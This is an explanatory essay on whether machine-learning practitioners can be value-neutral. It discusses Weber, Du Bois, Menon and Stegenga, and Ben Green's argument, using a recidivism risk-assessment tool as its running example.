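# Can data scientists and machine-learning practitioners be value-neutral?

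## What value-neutral science means, and where values could enter a machine-learning project

Value-neutrality in science is the idea that researchers' moral, social and political values should not affect what they conclude from the evidence. Philosophers developed the modern debate with the natural and social sciences in mind, and have recently extended it to machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. The debate concerns practitioners, meaning anyone who designs, trains, evaluates or deploys such systems, in research or in industry. Some practitioners see their work as technical and politics as other people's responsibility. Others think the work is unavoidably political, in the broad sense that it affects how things such as rights, money and status are distributed in a society.

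In criminal courts, for example, judges increasingly consult statistical estimates of how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Suppose a state asks a team of data scientists to build a tool that produces these estimates. One member worries that the tool will disadvantage poor defendants. Another replies that the team's job is to be accurate, not political, and that the legislature can deal with the rest.

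People who have studied these tools dispute that reply for more than one reason. In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, Eaglin examines the choices developers make when building the tools and concludes that they require judgements about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) argues that the central ethical question about risk assessment is its purpose, and not simply its bias or accuracy. If that is right, the team could build a very accurate tool without addressing the main question, which is whether anyone should use statistics to forecast the crimes of individuals.

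### An ideal and a thesis

The value-free ideal is the norm that non-epistemic values (moral, social, political, commercial or practical ones) should not influence how scientists assess evidence and accept conclusions. In the slightly softer version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, scientists should strive to minimise that influence. As Elliott points out in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, the ideal is that scientists ought not to let values play a role in science, which does not deny that values do play one. A biased study therefore violates the ideal but does not refute it.

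The value-neutrality thesis holds that scientists can, at least in principle, assess evidence and accept conclusions without making non-epistemic value judgements. It is a claim about what is possible and, unlike the ideal, is either true or false.

The claim that practitioners can be value-neutral is connected to the ideal that they should be, because an ideal that nobody can even approach gives poor guidance. But someone could accept either one without the other. One person could grant that the team can keep its values out of the analysis but think that it should not, perhaps because policy-makers would then find the results less useful. Another could doubt that any team ever manages it and still keep the ideal as a guide, a position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly leaves room for. So evidence that practitioners fall short of neutrality counts against the claim that they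 can be neutral only if it shows that they could not have done otherwise. It counts against the ideal only with a further argument about what they should aim at.

Neither the ideal nor the thesis covers the whole of science. A division of research that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber has four stages: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting an answer, and spreading and applying the results. Almost everyone accepts that values shape the first and the last. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, compares a project to count the ants in her backyard with one on how mutations change the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus. Both would add to knowledge, but a practical and moral difference justifies funding only the work on the virus. Douglas writes in *Values in Science* that philosophers of science never contested this kind of influence. The dispute is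 about gathering evidence and accepting answers. A defender of the ideal can therefore admit that the state had political reasons for wanting a tool to predict reoffending, and insist only that those reasons not influence what the team concludes from the court records.

### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

The name "value-free" is slightly misleading, since the ideal allows epistemic values, the qualities that scientists prize because they think these help them reach the truth. The standard list, from a 1977 paper by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, is accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. On this account, a good theory fits the observations, is consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, applies beyond the cases it was made for, avoids needless complication, and leads to new findings. Douglas suggests that a more exact label would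 be the "epistemic-values-only-in-scientific-inference ideal".

Kuhn called these qualities values because they do not work like rules. Two scientists can accept all of them and still disagree, since one may care more about simplicity and the other about scope, or they may differ over which theory is simpler. The textbook example is fitting a curve to data. A more complicated curve passes closer to the points but is harder to state, and the data do not determine how to weigh fit against simplicity. Most philosophers regard this kind of judgement as harmless, because both qualities are supposed to be signs of truth.

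Suppose a team must choose between two formulas for predicting reoffending. One uses only a defendant's age and number of past arrests, while the other uses forty variables and matches past records somewhat better. If the team prefers the short formula because short formulas tend to hold up better on people outside the records, the value is epistemic. If it prefers the same formula because a judge can explain it to the defendant, the value is non-epistemic. Some philosophers, including Helen Longino, doubt that this boundary is as firm as the ideal of value-neutral science requires, because preferring one epistemic value over another may itself rest on social values.

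### Three things people call neutral

"Neutral" can describe an inference, a product or a person's public stance, and the team members use all three senses in their dispute without saying so.

Neutrality of inference concerns what the team concludes. An estimate is neutral in this sense if the evidence and epistemic values alone support it. The value-free ideal concerns this kind of neutrality, which is also the usual sense in philosophy. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) treats neutrality as being at issue when people use ethical, social or political values to make scientific decisions. Neutrality of the product concerns whom the tool helps or harms once courts rely on it. A tool that lengthens some sentences and shortens others is not neutral in this sense, even if the team's analysis was careful. Neutrality of stance concerns what practitioners say and do in public,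 for instance whether a team member tells a newspaper that the state should scrap the tool.

These vary independently. A team could estimate reoffending rates with complete impartiality and still deliver a tool that harms one neighbourhood, and some of its members could testify against the tool in the legislature. An analyst who has never voiced a political opinion might interpret every borderline result in the client's favour.

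Much of the dispute over neutrality in data science comes from sliding between these meanings. When the team member says that the job is to be accurate, they are talking about inference, but a critic who answers that the tool will keep people in prison is talking about the product. The team member may hear this as an accusation of falsifying results, truthfully deny it, and assume that the critic has been refuted. People can just as easily slide in the other direction and conclude that, because the inference was sound, the tool is neutral and its builders need not take a position on its use, but neither conclusion follows.

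Confusion about what value-neutral science means is older than machine learning. In *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, Elliott quotes the historian Robert Proctor's remark that value-freedom "has meant different things to different people at different times", and notes that its champions included people trying to stop states and religions from suppressing science. Even philosophers use the terms inconsistently. Hugh Lacey divides value-free science into impartiality, neutrality and autonomy, and by "neutrality" he means only that theories describe how things are, not how they should be.

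### How a value can bear on a choice

The claim that an inference is or is not value-laden is ambiguous. Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, distinguishes four ways values relate to choices: they can cause a choice, be affected by it, motivate it or justify it.

Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* retells her example of a politician who votes to expand healthcare benefits for elderly people. His motive is money, because he owns a nursing-home company that will profit from the expansion. In public he may offer the justification that something has to be done about inequalities and gaps in care, and this may be a good justification even though it is not what moved him. The vote also has effects on his patients and his bank balance, which would be the same whatever he had in mind.

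A value can cause a scientist's choice without motivating it, and such causes can be harder to see than motives. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health, concerned that biomedical research had long left out female organisms, adopted a policy encouraging researchers to collect and report data by sex. Ward observes that the policy has shaped a huge number of choices by scientists who may not care about equality or even know why the policy exists. A data scientist who drops a variable because the company handbook forbids it is in much the same position.

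Ward thinks that many disagreements about values in science are only apparent, because one side is talking about what motivates a choice and the other about what the choice affects. Suppose two versions of the reoffending tool are equally good by every epistemic standard, and the team tosses a coin to pick one. No moral or political preference motivated the choice, but it may still change who goes to prison, so values are still involved because the choice affects them. Ward also thinks that someone who decides at random has given up on justifying the result.

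Two of the four relations are less interesting than the others. If values influence the decision to start a project, they are among the causes of everything that happens in it, and any choice whose errors would hurt somebody affects things people value, more or less by definition. Ward therefore regards the claims that values cause a choice and that a choice affects what people value as close to trivial, and Sterkenburg follows her in concentrating on motives and justifications in machine learning. Ward applies the word "value-laden" to all four relations. It is less confusing to call a choice value-laden only if non-epistemic values cause it, motivate it or are needed to justify it, and to say that a choice that merely affects people's lives has consequences. The hardest question for the reoffending team is then at which points, if any, it could not defend a decision by evidence and epistemic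 values alone.

### The stages of a machine-learning project

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, examines tools like the one in the example and argues that developing them involves trade-offs that reflect values. He identifies six places where this might happen: framing the problem; data and the model's competencies; accuracy and explainability; conceptions of fairness; the choice of outputs; and transparency at deployment. These roughly follow the order in which a team works.

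The project starts with the state wanting to know who is likely to reoffend. A computer can't calculate this until the team turns it into a prediction task, with a target variable (the thing to predict), data and a measure of success. This step is called problem formulation. The team has to decide whether "reoffend" means a new arrest or a new conviction, and whether to count one year or three. It also has to decide whether the tool should give a probability, a score from one to ten, or a label such as "high risk". Biddle places this choice of outputs under algorithm design. Sterkenburg prefers to treat it as part of stating the problem, along with the choice of loss function, the formula that sets how heavily each kind of mistake counts.

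The team next gathers data, in this case records of past defendants and what they went on to do. It decides which courts and years to draw on and which facts about each person to include. These decisions limit what the finished tool can do. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues built an early system for reading handwritten digits, using zip codes from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They noted that it failed on writing styles absent from those examples.

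The learning algorithm is the procedure that derives a general rule from data. For the digit reader, it took small greyscale images, each labelled with the correct digit, and adjusted the settings of a neural network (a large formula) until the network's answers matched the labels well. The trained model is the network with its settings fixed, ready to assign a digit to a new image. People call both of them "the algorithm", and Sterkenburg points out that Biddle does so within a few pages. The difference matters to the dispute because a designer might choose a learning algorithm for purely epistemic reasons and still produce, from a particular set of court records, a model that raises moral questions. Explainability, the ease with which a person can follow how the model reached its answer, can be a consideration both in designing the learning algorithm and in judging the trained model.

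The team then evaluates the model by running it on cases kept back from training, counting the errors, and deciding whether the result is good enough. It may also check how the errors fall on different groups, which involves conceptions of fairness. Researchers often compare models on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with an agreed way of scoring, and these involve further decisions. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point to the selection of tasks, the standard for judging whether a test measures what it is meant to, and path dependence, in which a popular benchmark favours certain kinds of model and their success then entrenches the benchmark.

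The last stage is deployment, when judges start to use the scores. Somebody decides what the scores may influence and how much of the tool's workings the defendant and the public can inspect. Biddle discusses *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, an influential 2016 court decision on the use of proprietary prediction algorithms in sentencing.

The value-free ideal applies to inference, but it is not obvious which of these steps is the inference. It could be the learning step, in which the computer generalises from past defendants to future ones, or the team's decision to accept the trained model as good enough. The ideal's requirements differ between the two, so someone who defends neutrality in the learning step has not yet defended it in the decision to accept the model.

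Brown reports in *For Values in Science* that there is a near consensus among philosophers who specialise in values and science that the ideal of value-neutral science is untenable, though new defences of it appear regularly. One view of the practitioner's position is that neutrality remains a sound working ideal, so the team should keep non-epistemic values out of its conclusions as far as it can and leave the political choices to people with the authority to make them. A second view, which Ben Green has pressed for data science, is that neutrality is impossible and practitioners are political actors, whether or not they say so. A third is that nobody can remove values from the work, but practitioners can manage their influence responsibly. Elliott thinks efforts should now focus on managing that influence.

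## The case for neutrality as a working ideal

Defenders of neutrality as a working ideal argue that society benefits when scientists try to keep their moral and political preferences out of their conclusions. Max Weber gave the classic statement of this view in a lecture to students in Munich on 7 November 1917, according to *Max Weber's "Science as a Vocation"* (2018).

### Weber on means and ends

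Weber (1919) argued in *Science as a Vocation* that scientists can do a lot to help people choose the means to their ends. If someone wants a certain result, a scientist can tell them which methods would bring it about, what side effects to expect, and whether their aims are consistent with one another. But no scientist can establish that the result is worth wanting. Doctors, for instance, assume they should preserve life and reduce suffering. Research helps them do this, but it does not show that life is worth preserving in every case.

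An earlier essay, *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), makes the point in terms of trade-offs. Pursuing almost any goal means giving up some of another. A scientist can estimate the loss, but the person who has to act must decide whether to accept it. A data scientist working on the reoffending tool could estimate how many crimes the state would prevent by detaining everyone above a certain score, and how many of those people would never have reoffended. On Weber's account, those estimates do not determine how many needless detentions are acceptable for each crime prevented.

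Weber thought this was a limit in principle, which more data would not remove. Values conflict, and he knew of no scientific way to choose between them. Speaking in the fourth year of the First World War, he said he did not know how anyone could decide scientifically between the value of French and German culture. In his 1904 essay, he also insisted that the middle course is no more scientific than the most extreme party ideals, so a team does not become neutral by splitting the difference between prosecutors and defence lawyers.

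His other argument concerns professors' authority over students, who have to attend lectures for the sake of their careers and listen in silence. Weber considered it irresponsible to use that position to promote a party. A teacher lecturing on democracy should describe its forms, compare them with undemocratic ones and explain the effects of each, so that students can judge by their own ideals. He also condemned the subtler method of selecting facts that favour one side and letting them "speak for themselves".

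None of this requires scientists to stay out of politics. Weber said taking a clear stand at a political meeting is "one's damned duty", and professors who want to intervene in public controversies can do so in the press or in associations, where opponents can answer them. The same reasoning applies to a data scientist who briefs a judge, since the judge usually can't check the model. Weber would have no objection if a member of the reoffending team campaigned openly against the tool, but if they quietly adjusted the scores to make sentences more lenient, they would be using technical authority for a political purpose that nobody in court could contest.

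Weber demanded that investigators keep their findings about the facts strictly separate from their judgements about whether the facts are good or bad, but he did not want to remove values from research altogether. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), he wrote that social scientists select their problems for their relevance to values, and he was exasperated that critics kept raising this as an objection. He even thought that unusual political convictions could help a scholar. In his view, an anarchist can be a good legal scholar because someone who doubts the validity of law in general may notice problems in assumptions that other lawyers take for granted.

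The 1917 essay also raises a difficulty for practitioners who treat their goal as given. Weber observed that people who agree on a general goal nearly always find, once they start to discuss the means, that they understood the goal differently. He thought that purely empirical analysis could identify the right means only if the end was completely unambiguous. "Reduce reoffending" is ambiguous, so someone has to make it more precise before the team can work on means alone. Weber's argument does not authorize the team to do this for the state.

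### Du Bois on science in a democracy

Weber's argument relies heavily on his belief that conflicts between values have no scientific solution, which many philosophers would dispute. But the ideal does not depend on that belief. W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and historian, sometimes suggested that social scientists could discover moral facts, but still argued that they should seek nothing but the truth. Bright (2017) reconstructs his reasons in *Du Bois’ Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*.

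Du Bois distinguished between the immediate and the mediate aim of science. The immediate aim is what motivates scientists while they work, and he thought it should be truth alone. The mediate aim is a society's reason for supporting science, which for Du Bois was to supply information that a democracy could use to guide reform. In an 1898 essay, he warned that scientists who made reform their immediate aim would tend to fail both at finding the truth and at guiding reform.

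One of Du Bois's reasons was public trust. He wanted to study the lives of Black Americans, and he expected people in the South, Black and white, to assume that any such study had a political scheme behind it. Social researchers had often attached themselves to such schemes. Bright warns that people who suspect a hidden programme may refuse to let the research go ahead or to act on its results. The argument is strongest where the public is divided over values. Prosecutors and public defenders, for example, want different things from the courts, and both can rely on an estimate of reoffending only if they believe that the team would have reported the same figure whichever side it favoured.

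Du Bois also thought that democracies make better decisions when many people interpret the same facts in the light of their own experience. He defended votes for women partly by arguing that no man can know women's wants as well as women do. Suppose several hypotheses fit the data equally well, and a scientist endorses one because believing it would do the most good. On Bright's reading, that scientist has replaced the public's judgement with one person's. Du Bois would have the scientist present every hypothesis that the evidence allows and let citizens and their representatives decide how to act on them.

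Du Bois applied this standard to his allies as well as his opponents. His main example of failure to meet it was the American historians of the Civil War and Reconstruction, who he thought had distorted the record to promote national harmony and guide policy. Some had claimed that slavery played little or no part in the Confederacy's decision to secede. Du Bois sympathised with the Black historians who wrote in response, but said that their work suffered from partisanship and a desire to prove a case.

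Du Bois believed that scientists with motives other than truth do worse work, but Bright concludes that this claim has not withstood scrutiny. Several philosophers have argued that a community of researchers with varied values can get closer to the truth than one of pure truth-seekers, provided its members criticise one another. Bright also thinks Du Bois did not adequately justify his empirical premise that the public distrusts scientists with other motives. If the public does distrust them, part of Du Bois's argument survives. Science done from mixed motives would then be of little use to a democracy, even if it were more accurate, because people would not believe it.

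Du Bois later regretted endorsing the ideal. The problems he studied required action before anyone could finish a proper investigation, and he compared himself to a bridge-builder who has to cross a stream without first testing the materials. On Bright's reading, Du Bois came to accept that urgency can justify acting on a hypothesis with less evidence than a scientist would normally require. This seriously limits the ideal in data science, where urgency is common. For example, a court that has to sentence people on Monday cannot wait for its data scientists to rule out every rival explanation.

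### Experts, officials and the Soviet warning

Weber and Du Bois both arrive at a division of labour in which experts report their findings and others decide what to do about them. In a democracy, those others should be officials who answer to the public. *Sisyphean science* (Menon and Stegenga 2023) presents this as a matter of justice, because policy should reflect the values of citizens in general. If scientists let their own values affect their conclusions, a small and unrepresentative group influences policy, and the public may be unable to see it. Voters can't remove a data scientist whose score is too harsh on defendants, as they could a legislator who was too harsh.

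This division of labour would also settle a conflict over authority between experts, whose standing comes from their knowledge, and officials, who owe theirs to elections. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) describes the division as giving each group its own territory, but argues that the ideal is self-defeating in this role. In regulatory risk assessment, scientists and policy-makers have kept up an appearance of neutrality by pretending that only policy-makers have to consider the consequences of error. This could leave nobody considering them properly. For example, a judge may treat a score of eight as the experts' verdict that a defendant is dangerous, while the experts regard it as a number for the judge to interpret.

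Some defenders of neutrality, including the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Gregor Betz, reply that experts can report their uncertainty and leave the decision to others. This argument works only if an official understands the report, can act on it and answers to the public for the result. Courts and legislatures can come fairly close to meeting these conditions. In a private company, the decision may fall to a product manager whom voters can't remove, so the democratic case for deferring to that person is much weaker.

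Defenders also point to what has happened when people allowed politics to determine scientific conclusions. The best-known case is Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who rejected Mendelian genetics, the basis of modern biology's account of heredity. He favoured Lamarckism, the theory that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Menon and Stegenga attribute his choice to a belief that Lamarckism was more consistent with Soviet principles, and describe the outcome as a disaster for genetics and agricultural biology. They also cite the study of primates before the 1970s, when men dominated the field and their unexamined assumptions about the sexes led to false theories about the reproductive strategies and social hierarchies of female primates.

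Lysenko's case is good evidence against letting political doctrine override biological evidence, but much weaker evidence against milder influences, such as demanding more proof before accepting a claim that would hurt people if it were false. Few critics of the value-free ideal want scientists to believe whatever suits their politics. The primatologists' case is closer to everyday data science, because no government imposed a doctrine on them. It is also more awkward for defenders of neutrality, because the primatologists' values were implicit and a sincere resolution to be neutral might not have exposed them.

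### How practitioners put the case

*Atomist or Holist?* (Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli, 2022) describes a conflict between two outlooks among data scientists. "Atomists" believe that facts and values are separate and should stay that way, while "holists" believe that they are inseparable. Atomists see themselves as puzzle solvers whose job is to make progress on the open problems, benchmark datasets and performance measures that their field supplies. They support the division of labour between researchers and policy-makers, and some fear that bringing values into research leads to dogmatism, citing Soviet science and the Catholic Church's treatment of Galileo. Holists see themselves as stewards who act on society's behalf. They believe that their technical knowledge gives them duties to the public, like a doctor's duties to a patient, and they fear rule by unaccountable technicians.

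This historical and conceptual sketch does not survey practitioners, so it does not show how many belong to either camp. It also ties the separation of facts and values to a wider set of beliefs, including individualism and a preference for markets. These views may often go together among data scientists, but they are not logically connected. Du Bois, for example, insisted on the separation because he wanted science to serve social reform.

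Many atomists object to ethics reviews. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, and had ethics experts examine papers that technical reviewers had flagged. Greene and colleagues set out several complaints about such reviews. One is that ethics reviewers may misunderstand the work. They might reject a paper on a method for explaining models because the model it explains is unfair, even though exposing the unfairness shows that the method works. Another is that the requirements put researchers on the defensive and could drive some to do "black market" research out of ethicists' sight. Atomists also consider ethical standards too subjective, and too variable between countries, for a conference to apply fairly.

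Atomists also fear that strict reviewers would stop ideas before anyone discovered what they were good for. In 2004 a chess program called Fruit became open source. It was much weaker than the best human players, but other programmers built on its ideas, and humans can now almost never beat successors such as Stockfish. Greene and colleagues also mention transformers, a neural-network design that succeeded on language tasks and later spread to computer vision.

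These complaints support the value-free ideal less than they might seem to. The complaint about the rejected paper on explanations concerns reviewers' competence, since better-qualified reviewers would not reject it. The chess example shows that poor early versions can be worth releasing, but a weak chess program only loses games, while a weak risk assessment could send people to prison. The complaint about subjectivity is the closest to Weber's view, though Greene and colleagues point out that subjective standards need not be arbitrary and that guidelines from biomedical research might be adaptable. More importantly, someone could accept the value-free ideal and still welcome ethics reviews, because reviewers can ask what a project might do to people without asking researchers to change their findings.

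A practitioner who says "I'm just an engineer" usually means that somebody else chose the goal. Weber similarly remarked that technicians often have to choose the lesser evil, but that they usually receive the main thing, the end, from others. This is reasonable as a claim about authority, since a team hired to estimate reoffending has no mandate to rewrite the sentencing laws, but it is less convincing as a claim about responsibility. Weber thought that scientists should make people face side effects and "inconvenient" facts, so an engineer who followed his advice would have to tell the state about the tool's likely harms even if nobody asked. Engineers also make a choice about ends when they decide whether to take the job, and the client can't make that choice for them.

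The other defence is that the work is basic research, too far from any application to raise political questions. Greene and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to distinguish abstract work, such as research on optimisation, from applied work in education or criminal justice. The defence has some force, because a person who finds a faster way to train neural networks can't foresee most of its uses. But the spread of transformers, which atomists cite as a reason not to restrict research, also shows how far the effects of basic work can reach. Not knowing the future uses may excuse a researcher from predicting them, but the work may still have political consequences.

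### Neutral tools, theorems and inferences

Practitioners sometimes defend neutrality by saying that tools are neutral. In the version Greene and colleagues report, a car can take a sick person to hospital or run somebody over. Similarly, someone could make a fairness algorithm produce unfair results by misspecifying the protected attributes, such as race or sex, on which it is meant to prevent discrimination. Atomists conclude that society should monitor and restrict applications of the technology rather than the technology itself.

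This is a weak claim, because almost anything can serve both good and bad purposes. A court could use the same score from the reoffending tool to detain a defendant or to offer them help with housing and addiction. But tools differ in what they make easy, and a score designed for sentencing will probably affect sentences. The value-free ideal is more demanding, but it applies to the team's inference, not to the tool, so its defenders can admit that some tools are bad in nearly all their likely uses.

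Neutral inference seems easiest to defend in mathematics. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026), a paper for a computing-education conference, examines the claim that the theorems of computer science are value-free. One example is the proof that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). This result seems to have nothing to do with anyone's politics.

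Dougherty replies that some results in the field have ethical content. Researchers developed differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding carefully measured noise to a database's answers, because they thought privacy mattered. Other theorems concern what a fair system can achieve. A teacher who leaves such results out of a course has also made a choice, and gives students a contestable picture of the subject.

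This reply is right about why people prove certain theorems and why teachers select them, but Weber had already granted that values guide selection. A proof that a method satisfies the definition of differential privacy is equally valid however much the reader cares about privacy. So theorems can be value-free in the sense that the ideal requires. But practitioners need much more than theorems. Dougherty notes that anyone who deploys a tool for predicting reoffending assumes that whether a person will reoffend can be reduced to a prediction from a list of features. No proof can show that this reduction preserves everything that matters.

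Dougherty's advice to teachers nevertheless resembles Weber's. Dougherty distinguishes political teaching, which deals with how people organise their common life, from politicised teaching, which takes sides in a partisan dispute. For example, Rice's theorem implies that no program can infallibly check arbitrary software for any non-trivial feature of its behaviour. After proving the theorem, a teacher might ask students which companies' products would have to do this to work as advertised. The students would do the ethical reasoning themselves, and the teacher would grade its quality without requiring a particular conclusion. Dougherty argues for this approach but does not test it on students.

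### Pursuing an ideal that nobody attains

Menon and Stegenga concede that science will never be completely value-free but argue that scientists should still pursue the ideal. The philosopher Sikorski counts them among its recent supporters.

Weber conceded that a teacher may not entirely succeed in suppressing personal sympathies, but he pointed out that teachers also make factual errors, and nobody thinks these cancel the duty to seek the truth. Bright similarly argues on Du Bois's behalf that people fall short of every virtue, so if falling short were enough to discredit an ideal, every ideal would be discredited.

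Menon and Stegenga argue that a state of affairs can be worth approaching even if nobody can reach it. World peace may be unattainable, but governments can still disarm and settle particular conflicts. A critic might object that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Menon and Stegenga accept this principle but say that it applies to actions, not states of affairs. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that a completely value-free science would be undesirable as well as impossible. They compare it to the ideal of complete detachment in some Indian philosophy. A life without any desire or pleasure sounds unattractive, but a person who strives for it may acquire useful self-control.

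Menon and Stegenga propose that scientists act as if science *should* be value-free, which means looking for the places where values have affected a conclusion and trying to reduce their number. They reject the claim that science is already value-free, and they also reject the advice to behave as if it were, since ignoring values does not remove them.

Menon and Stegenga define a "bifurcation point" as a place in an inference where two sets of values would lead from the same evidence to incompatible conclusions. Suppose two analysts on the reoffending team look at the same records. There is a bifurcation point if one concludes that a treatment programme reduces reoffending and the other denies that anyone can conclude this yet, because they disagree about how bad a false claim of success would be. There is none if one reports new arrests and the other reports new convictions, so long as both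 recognise that they are measuring different things. Menon and Stegenga count only disagreements between values that people actually hold, since otherwise there would be infinitely many.

With this definition, a defender has to show that scientists can come closer to the ideal and that doing so is worthwhile. The first is fairly easy to show. The analysts could collect more evidence until both were satisfied, for instance by randomly assigning defendants to the programme and comparing them with a control group. Menon and Stegenga observe that methods like random assignment and blinding, which take some decisions out of researchers' hands, are already routine. In *Bias in science can and must be exposed*, written for a general audience, Stegenga says that scientists can use such methods to gradually remove their prejudices.

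Showing that pursuing neutrality is worthwhile is harder, because each step towards it has drawbacks. Gathering more evidence takes time and money, and some experiments would be unethical. Scientists can also avoid disagreement by making their conclusions vaguer, but a conclusion can become too vague to act on. Menon and Stegenga admit that the drawbacks will sometimes outweigh the benefits, and that deciding when they do requires a value judgement. But the ideal they defend covers only the inference from evidence to conclusion, so a value judgement about whether to pay for another study doesn't violate it.

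Partial success could also make things worse, because a team might remove the values its members argue about, keep the ones they share, and present the result as neutral. Elliott notes that some people have promoted value-freedom to conceal the social aspects of science. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, Weber complained that academics who spoke for dominant interests under a pretence of neutrality had better chances of promotion, but he held that a dishonest imitation of an ideal is no argument against the ideal. This is logically fair, but it does not help a team that is sincerely mistaken. Menon and Stegenga suggest bringing in people with different values, who may notice biases that a field has overlooked. Without them, the team studying reoffending could resolve every disagreement among its own members and still reach a conclusion that public defenders,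 looking at the same records, would have good reason to reject.

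## The case that neutrality is impossible and that data scientists are political actors

Some critics think a data science team could never be neutral, however carefully it chose its members. Ben Green, an applied mathematician who teaches at the University of Michigan and once worked as a data scientist for the City of Boston, has made the fullest case for this view. *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018) argues that data scientists should give up the idea that they are neutral and openly commit themselves to social justice. Green revised the essay over several years, and the final version appeared in a special journal issue, *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021).

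Green uses "political" in the broad sense, borrowing the political scientist Harold Lasswell's phrase "who gets what, when, how". In this sense, people who build a tool that influences criminal sentences are political actors almost by definition, even if they never vote. Green's more controversial claims are that practitioners cannot be neutral and that they do harm by trying.

Green presents his case as a dialogue with a well-meaning sceptic who retreats through three defences. He took these from his own experience of debates among data scientists. He considers them the most common and compelling arguments against his position, but does not claim that they represent the whole field.

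### "I'm just an engineer"

Sceptics first challenge the defence that tools are neutral. One developer of facial recognition software defended his work by saying, "Anything can be used for good. Anything can be used for bad." When critics objected to a paper that used neural networks to classify crimes as gang-related, a senior author answered that it was basic research. In *The dangerous myth of ‘neutral’ technology*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) finds the same assumption in the phrase "dual-use" technology, and complains that it implies the user alone chooses between good and bad effects.

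Green's answer draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who compared technological innovations to laws because both can set a framework for public life that lasts for generations. Winner's best-known example concerns Robert Moses, the official behind many of New York's roads and parks. On Winner's account, Moses built the bridges over Long Island's parkways so low that buses could not pass under them. Poorer and non-white city residents, who relied on buses, would have had trouble reaching the parks that the parkways led to.

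The story may be wrong. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out that the authorities already barred buses and other commercial vehicles from the parkways, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them out, and that people could reach the beaches by other roads. The same year, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper treated the story as an urban legend. Green cites both critiques. He nevertheless states Moses's motive as fact in his earlier version, while in *Technology Ethics in Action* he writes only that Moses "purportedly" had it.

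Green also gives an example that doesn't require anyone to have had a bad motive, so his argument doesn't depend on Moses. The historian Peter Norton describes how cars brought chaos to American city streets in the 1920s. Many cities turned to traffic engineers as disinterested experts, and the engineers retimed the signals so that cars could flow freely. They assumed that efficient traffic was good for everyone, but according to Norton they helped redefine streets as places where pedestrians did not belong. Any other timing would also have favoured somebody, since a longer green light for drivers means a longer wait for people on foot.

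This is a good reply to the view that a tool is politically neutral until somebody misuses it. But it is about whether the product is neutral, not whether the inference is. The traffic engineers may have calculated the flow of cars correctly. Their mistake was to treat a faster flow as a benefit to everyone, which is a political judgement that Weber would have told them to leave to the city.

The example also leaves open how much responsibility engineers bear. Green thinks data scientists should be held accountable for their research but not fully responsible for how others deploy it. He also doesn't conclude that engineers should have more say over society, and he warns that democracy is in danger when unelected experts make important decisions out of public view. Menon and Stegenga share this worry and conclude that experts should keep their values out of their findings, whereas Green concludes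 that experts already exercise political power and that the public can control it only if experts admit they have it.

### "Our job isn't to take political stances"

A sceptic who accepts all this may still think that the best response is to be as neutral as possible. Green's reply, which is the centre of his case, can be set out in six steps:

1. Background, values and interests influence everyone who does science or takes part in politics.
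2. A data scientist therefore cannot be neutral.
3. People who try to be neutral need a starting point that they can treat as neutral, and they use existing social arrangements.
4. Working within those arrangements, or simply not acting, helps to preserve them.
5. Trying to be neutral is therefore a political position, and a conservative one.
6. Since data scientists cannot avoid taking political positions, they should act on principles that they have stated openly.

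Green uses "conservative" to mean favouring the status quo, whichever party supports it. His claim that neutrality is conservative does not depend on his claim that it is impossible, because he says in the earlier version that neutrality would be undesirable even if people could achieve it. A defender of neutrality therefore has to answer both claims.

Green bases the claim about influence on standpoint theory, which holds that social position shapes what people can know, and that people in marginalised positions can see what those in dominant ones miss. He quotes the philosopher Sandra Harding, who holds that "nothing in science can be protected from cultural influence", including its methods and its formal languages. Harding argues that the usual methods for securing objectivity can catch one scientist's peculiarities but not the values that lead a whole community to its problems, concepts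 and research designs. If two analysts independently count the reoffenders in the court records and get the same number, their agreement rules out a careless count. But it doesn't show whether an arrest is a good sign that somebody has committed a crime, because both analysts assumed that it was.

Green also borrows from Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, who called the scientist's "gaze from nowhere" an illusion because scientists always describe the world from some position in it. She proposed to keep objectivity but rebuild it on "situated knowledges", in which people acknowledge the position from which they make a claim and expose it to challenge.

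### The desert and the tundra

Green illustrates the claim about influence with two imaginary societies. Scientists in a desert might study evaporation closely and know little about ice, while the reverse might be true of scientists in the tundra. Even if both groups followed every rule of scientific objectivity, local interests would still shape what they knew.

The example shows that interests influence which questions people ask, but not that they bias the answers. If the desert scientists measured evaporation rates correctly, a visitor from the tundra who repeated the experiment under the same conditions would get the same result. Weber had already accepted that values guide the choice of problems, and in Ward's terms the local climate is a cause of the research and not part of its justification. Green himself says that the influence of scientists' interests does not make every finding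 arbitrary. He left the example out of the final version.

A better argument for Green is that a set of true answers can mislead if researchers chose the questions badly. If the reoffending team studies only defendants' characteristics, such as age and past arrests, it may estimate the effect of each one correctly. But without data on hearing times, it cannot discover that defendants miss court because hearings clash with their work shifts. A legislator who reads the report may conclude that defendants miss hearings because of the kind of people they are. The report as a whole therefore supports one policy over another, even though each estimate is unbiased.

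Harding's remedy for this sort of problem is a standard she calls "strong objectivity". It requires researchers to examine their own assumptions as critically as their data, and to start their research from the lives of people whom dominant groups overlook. The team might first ask defendants why they miss hearings, and then check their answers against the court timetable.

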